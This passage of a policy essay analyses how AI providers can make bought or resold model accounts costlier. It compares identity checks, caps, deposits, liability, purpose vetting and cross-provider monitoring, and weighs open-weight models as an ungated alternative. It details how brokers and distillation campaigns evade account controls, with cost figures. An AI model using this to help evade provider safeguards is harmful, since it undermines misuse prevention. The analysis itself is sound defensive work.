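Maleki and colleagues used Google's phone-verification prices from 2013 and 2014 to put the overestimate at a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They did not model identity checks, but the same arithmetic applies. In a made-up example, finding a villager costs $45 and each account costs another $5. One account then costs $50, but if the villager may open five, each costs $14. The single-account price therefore overstates the cost per account by a factor of 3.6.

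Maleki and colleagues also compared ways to close that gap. In their example, a buyer gets 60 accounts for $5.38 by using SIM cards that cost 42 cents and support five accounts each. Raising the price of a single phone code by a cent would cost honest users a cent but wouldn't affect the buyer, who uses SIM cards. Limiting each number to three accounts would raise the buyer's bill to $8.74 without changing the price of a single account. The calculation doesn't account for the cost of enforcing the limit or for people with good reason to want more than three accounts.

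A provider can accommodate those people by counting individuals instead of accounts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests giving each person at most one root credential and tying every AI agent they run to it. A provider that applied the same idea to accounts could let a programmer keep separate work and private accounts and treat the two as one customer.

Repeated checks are least burdensome for honest users when they are rare, and most expensive for buyers when they are unannounced. Some users will be asleep or travelling when a check arrives, so the provider should suspend an account after a missed check rather than close it.

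**Usage caps** work less well against distillation than against resale. The accounts in the campaign that Anthropic linked to Alibaba averaged about 26 exchanges a day each. Under a cap of 100 a day, the same campaign could have run on 6,400 accounts, about a quarter of the number it used. A cap low enough to hinder the campaign would also stop ordinary programmers. Resellers are more affected by caps because they profit by packing as many customers as possible into one subscription.

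A deposit adds the same sum to the cost of every account that the provider closes for abuse. In an invented example, forfeiting a $100 deposit would raise the cost of a working Claude account from $62.50 to $162.50, and of 20,000 accounts from $1.25 million to $3.25 million. An honest user with a 1% chance of a wrongful ban would lose $1 on average, but would first have to find the $100, which is a lot of money in many countries where Claude is available. If the person who registered an account could reclaim the deposit by closing it, they would have a reason to betray whoever bought the account from them. Idena tried this, and operators responded by paying people wages instead.

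**Legal liability** raises the price only where sellers know about the law and fear it. Some Americans lent their names to North Korean workers for a few thousand dollars despite the risk of prison. Liability works better against businesses, which can't easily claim ignorance. After Russia banned registering accounts for others, sellers of phone codes suspended sales of Russian numbers. A similar law against brokers who recruit people to pass checks would avoid punishing the villagers, but it wouldn't reach brokers in countries without such a law.

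**Vetting of purpose** examines an applicant's intended use of the model, and a paid stand-in has none of their own. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that applicants submit a statement of intended use, which the AI company would review much as universities review dangerous research. Egan and Heim caution that such statements are hard to verify. Even without verifying a statement, the provider can compare it with how the account is later used.

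**Monitoring across accounts** is the only one of the seven that can close a whole network at once. Resellers can respond by spreading their accounts over several AI companies, so that each company sees only a small part of the operation. Egan and Heim describe private set intersection, a technique that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the others. They note that American antitrust law may restrict this cooperation between competitors, and recommend that the government publish guidance on what the law allows.

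No single measure makes access expensive for every buyer. A one-account rule combined with monitoring is probably the best protection against bulk abuse, because each time the provider closes a network of accounts, fewer people are left who can pass the checks. For a buyer who needs just one account, only vetting of purpose raises the price much, but it also burdens honest applicants the most.

### What vetted users should still be refused

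Even good vetting lets some of the wrong people in. If a provider approves 10,000 users and one in a thousand has sold access or lied about their work, ten accounts are in the wrong hands. If the model helps the people using them find flaws in software, the damage may be serious, but companies can fix the flaws and restore their systems. Helping just one of them make a dangerous virus may be enough to start a pandemic, and vetting ten times as strict would still leave one account in the wrong hands.

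Closing a bought account after it has received a dangerous answer doesn't help, because the buyer keeps the answer. The provider therefore has to keep safeguards against the most dangerous answers on for everyone, including vetted users. An attacker would then have to defeat the safeguards as well as buy an account.

This hurts the vaccine researcher in Wybitul's example, who may need some of the same knowledge. A provider can reduce the harm by keeping the strictest refusals narrow. For instance, it could answer a certified researcher's question about antibodies but refuse everyone who asks for a complete method of making a virus more dangerous. Wybitul acknowledges that this distinction is sometimes hard to make, because an attacker can break a harmful project into ordinary questions and some knowledge is essential for harmless work.

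For cybersecurity, *Asymmetry by Design* describes an arrangement in which the developer or a government would keep tight control of a powerful model and use it to test other organisations' defences. A hospital, for example, would get a report on its weaknesses but no access to the model, so its employees would have no login to sell. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes further and sets a level of capability above which nobody should build or deploy a system, whatever the access rules.

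### How long a gate stays useful

Restricting access to a capability matters only while people can't get it elsewhere. Open-weight models are the main alternative, because anyone can download and run them, and the developer can neither monitor users nor ban them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 finding that the best of them, GLM-5.3, matched the cybersecurity scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If that lag holds, a capability that first appeared in a closed model in November 2026 will be available for anyone to download by about May or June 2027.

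In summer 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gave a similar estimate. It put the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute cautioned that open models might take longer to match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

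Open models can be used without a verified account, and they also come with few working safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive cybersecurity and potentially dangerous biology that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

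Once an open model catches up with a closed one, using the open model may be cheaper than buying an account for the closed one. On one of AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5. A long attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus, or about $147.50 including $62.50 for a bought account.

The gate therefore protects only about the last six months of progress in cybersecurity. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, so how quickly they get access matters as much as how well the gate keeps attackers out. If a provider takes two months to approve a hospital's security team, the team has four or five months left to prepare. The provider should also review each restriction when an open model reaches the same level, because the check then still burdens honest users but denies attackers very little.

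Controls on bulk accounts could make open models lag further behind closed ones if developers of open models rely on distilling closed ones. The public record doesn't show how much they rely on it.

### What a provider could measure

Nobody outside the AI companies can fill in the cost formula for an identity check. Maleki and colleagues had the same difficulty with phone verification and relied on prices from 2013 and 2014, because they could find no current set that covered codes, SIM cards and reuse together. A provider could settle much of the uncertainty by publishing several figures.

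*Test purchases* would show what share of bought accounts work. At $50 each, 100 Claude accounts would cost $5,000. If 80 of them worked, the true share would probably be between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to be useful. The provider would be paying brokers for accounts registered in real people's names, so it should buy few accounts, tell those people afterwards and delete their data.

*Street prices* cost less to collect and involve no purchases. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 public job advertisements from a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, and independently sorted them by type. The median offer was $13 per worker for eight jobs involving account fraud, and $60 an hour for four that involved standing in for another person. Twelve jobs on one day are too few to establish a going rate. The figures are also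 offers, not wages paid, and employers had filled few of the advertised places even though plenty of workers had applied. Repeating the method every week across several markets would show whether a new check had raised prices.

A provider will underestimate *account life* if it averages only the accounts it has closed, because that leaves out those still working. It should instead track the accounts it bought in its own tests, leave them subject to normal detection, and report how many survive after a day, a week, a month and six months. The first-day figures would matter most for attackers, and the figures for later months for resellers.

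Providers should report errors alongside these figures. A provider could report how many people fail the check, by country and type of document, how many win an appeal, and how long they wait. For a vetted tier, it could also report how many applicants it rejected, how many approved users it later removed, and how many of those removed had sold or lent their access.

Publishing such data could help sellers learn which accounts last longest. To reduce this risk, the provider could wait three months and report totals without explaining how it caught anyone. It could also test a new check by introducing it first in a few randomly chosen countries. If prices rose only there, the check would be the likely cause, although brokers could make the comparison less reliable by recruiting in countries that didn't have the check yet.
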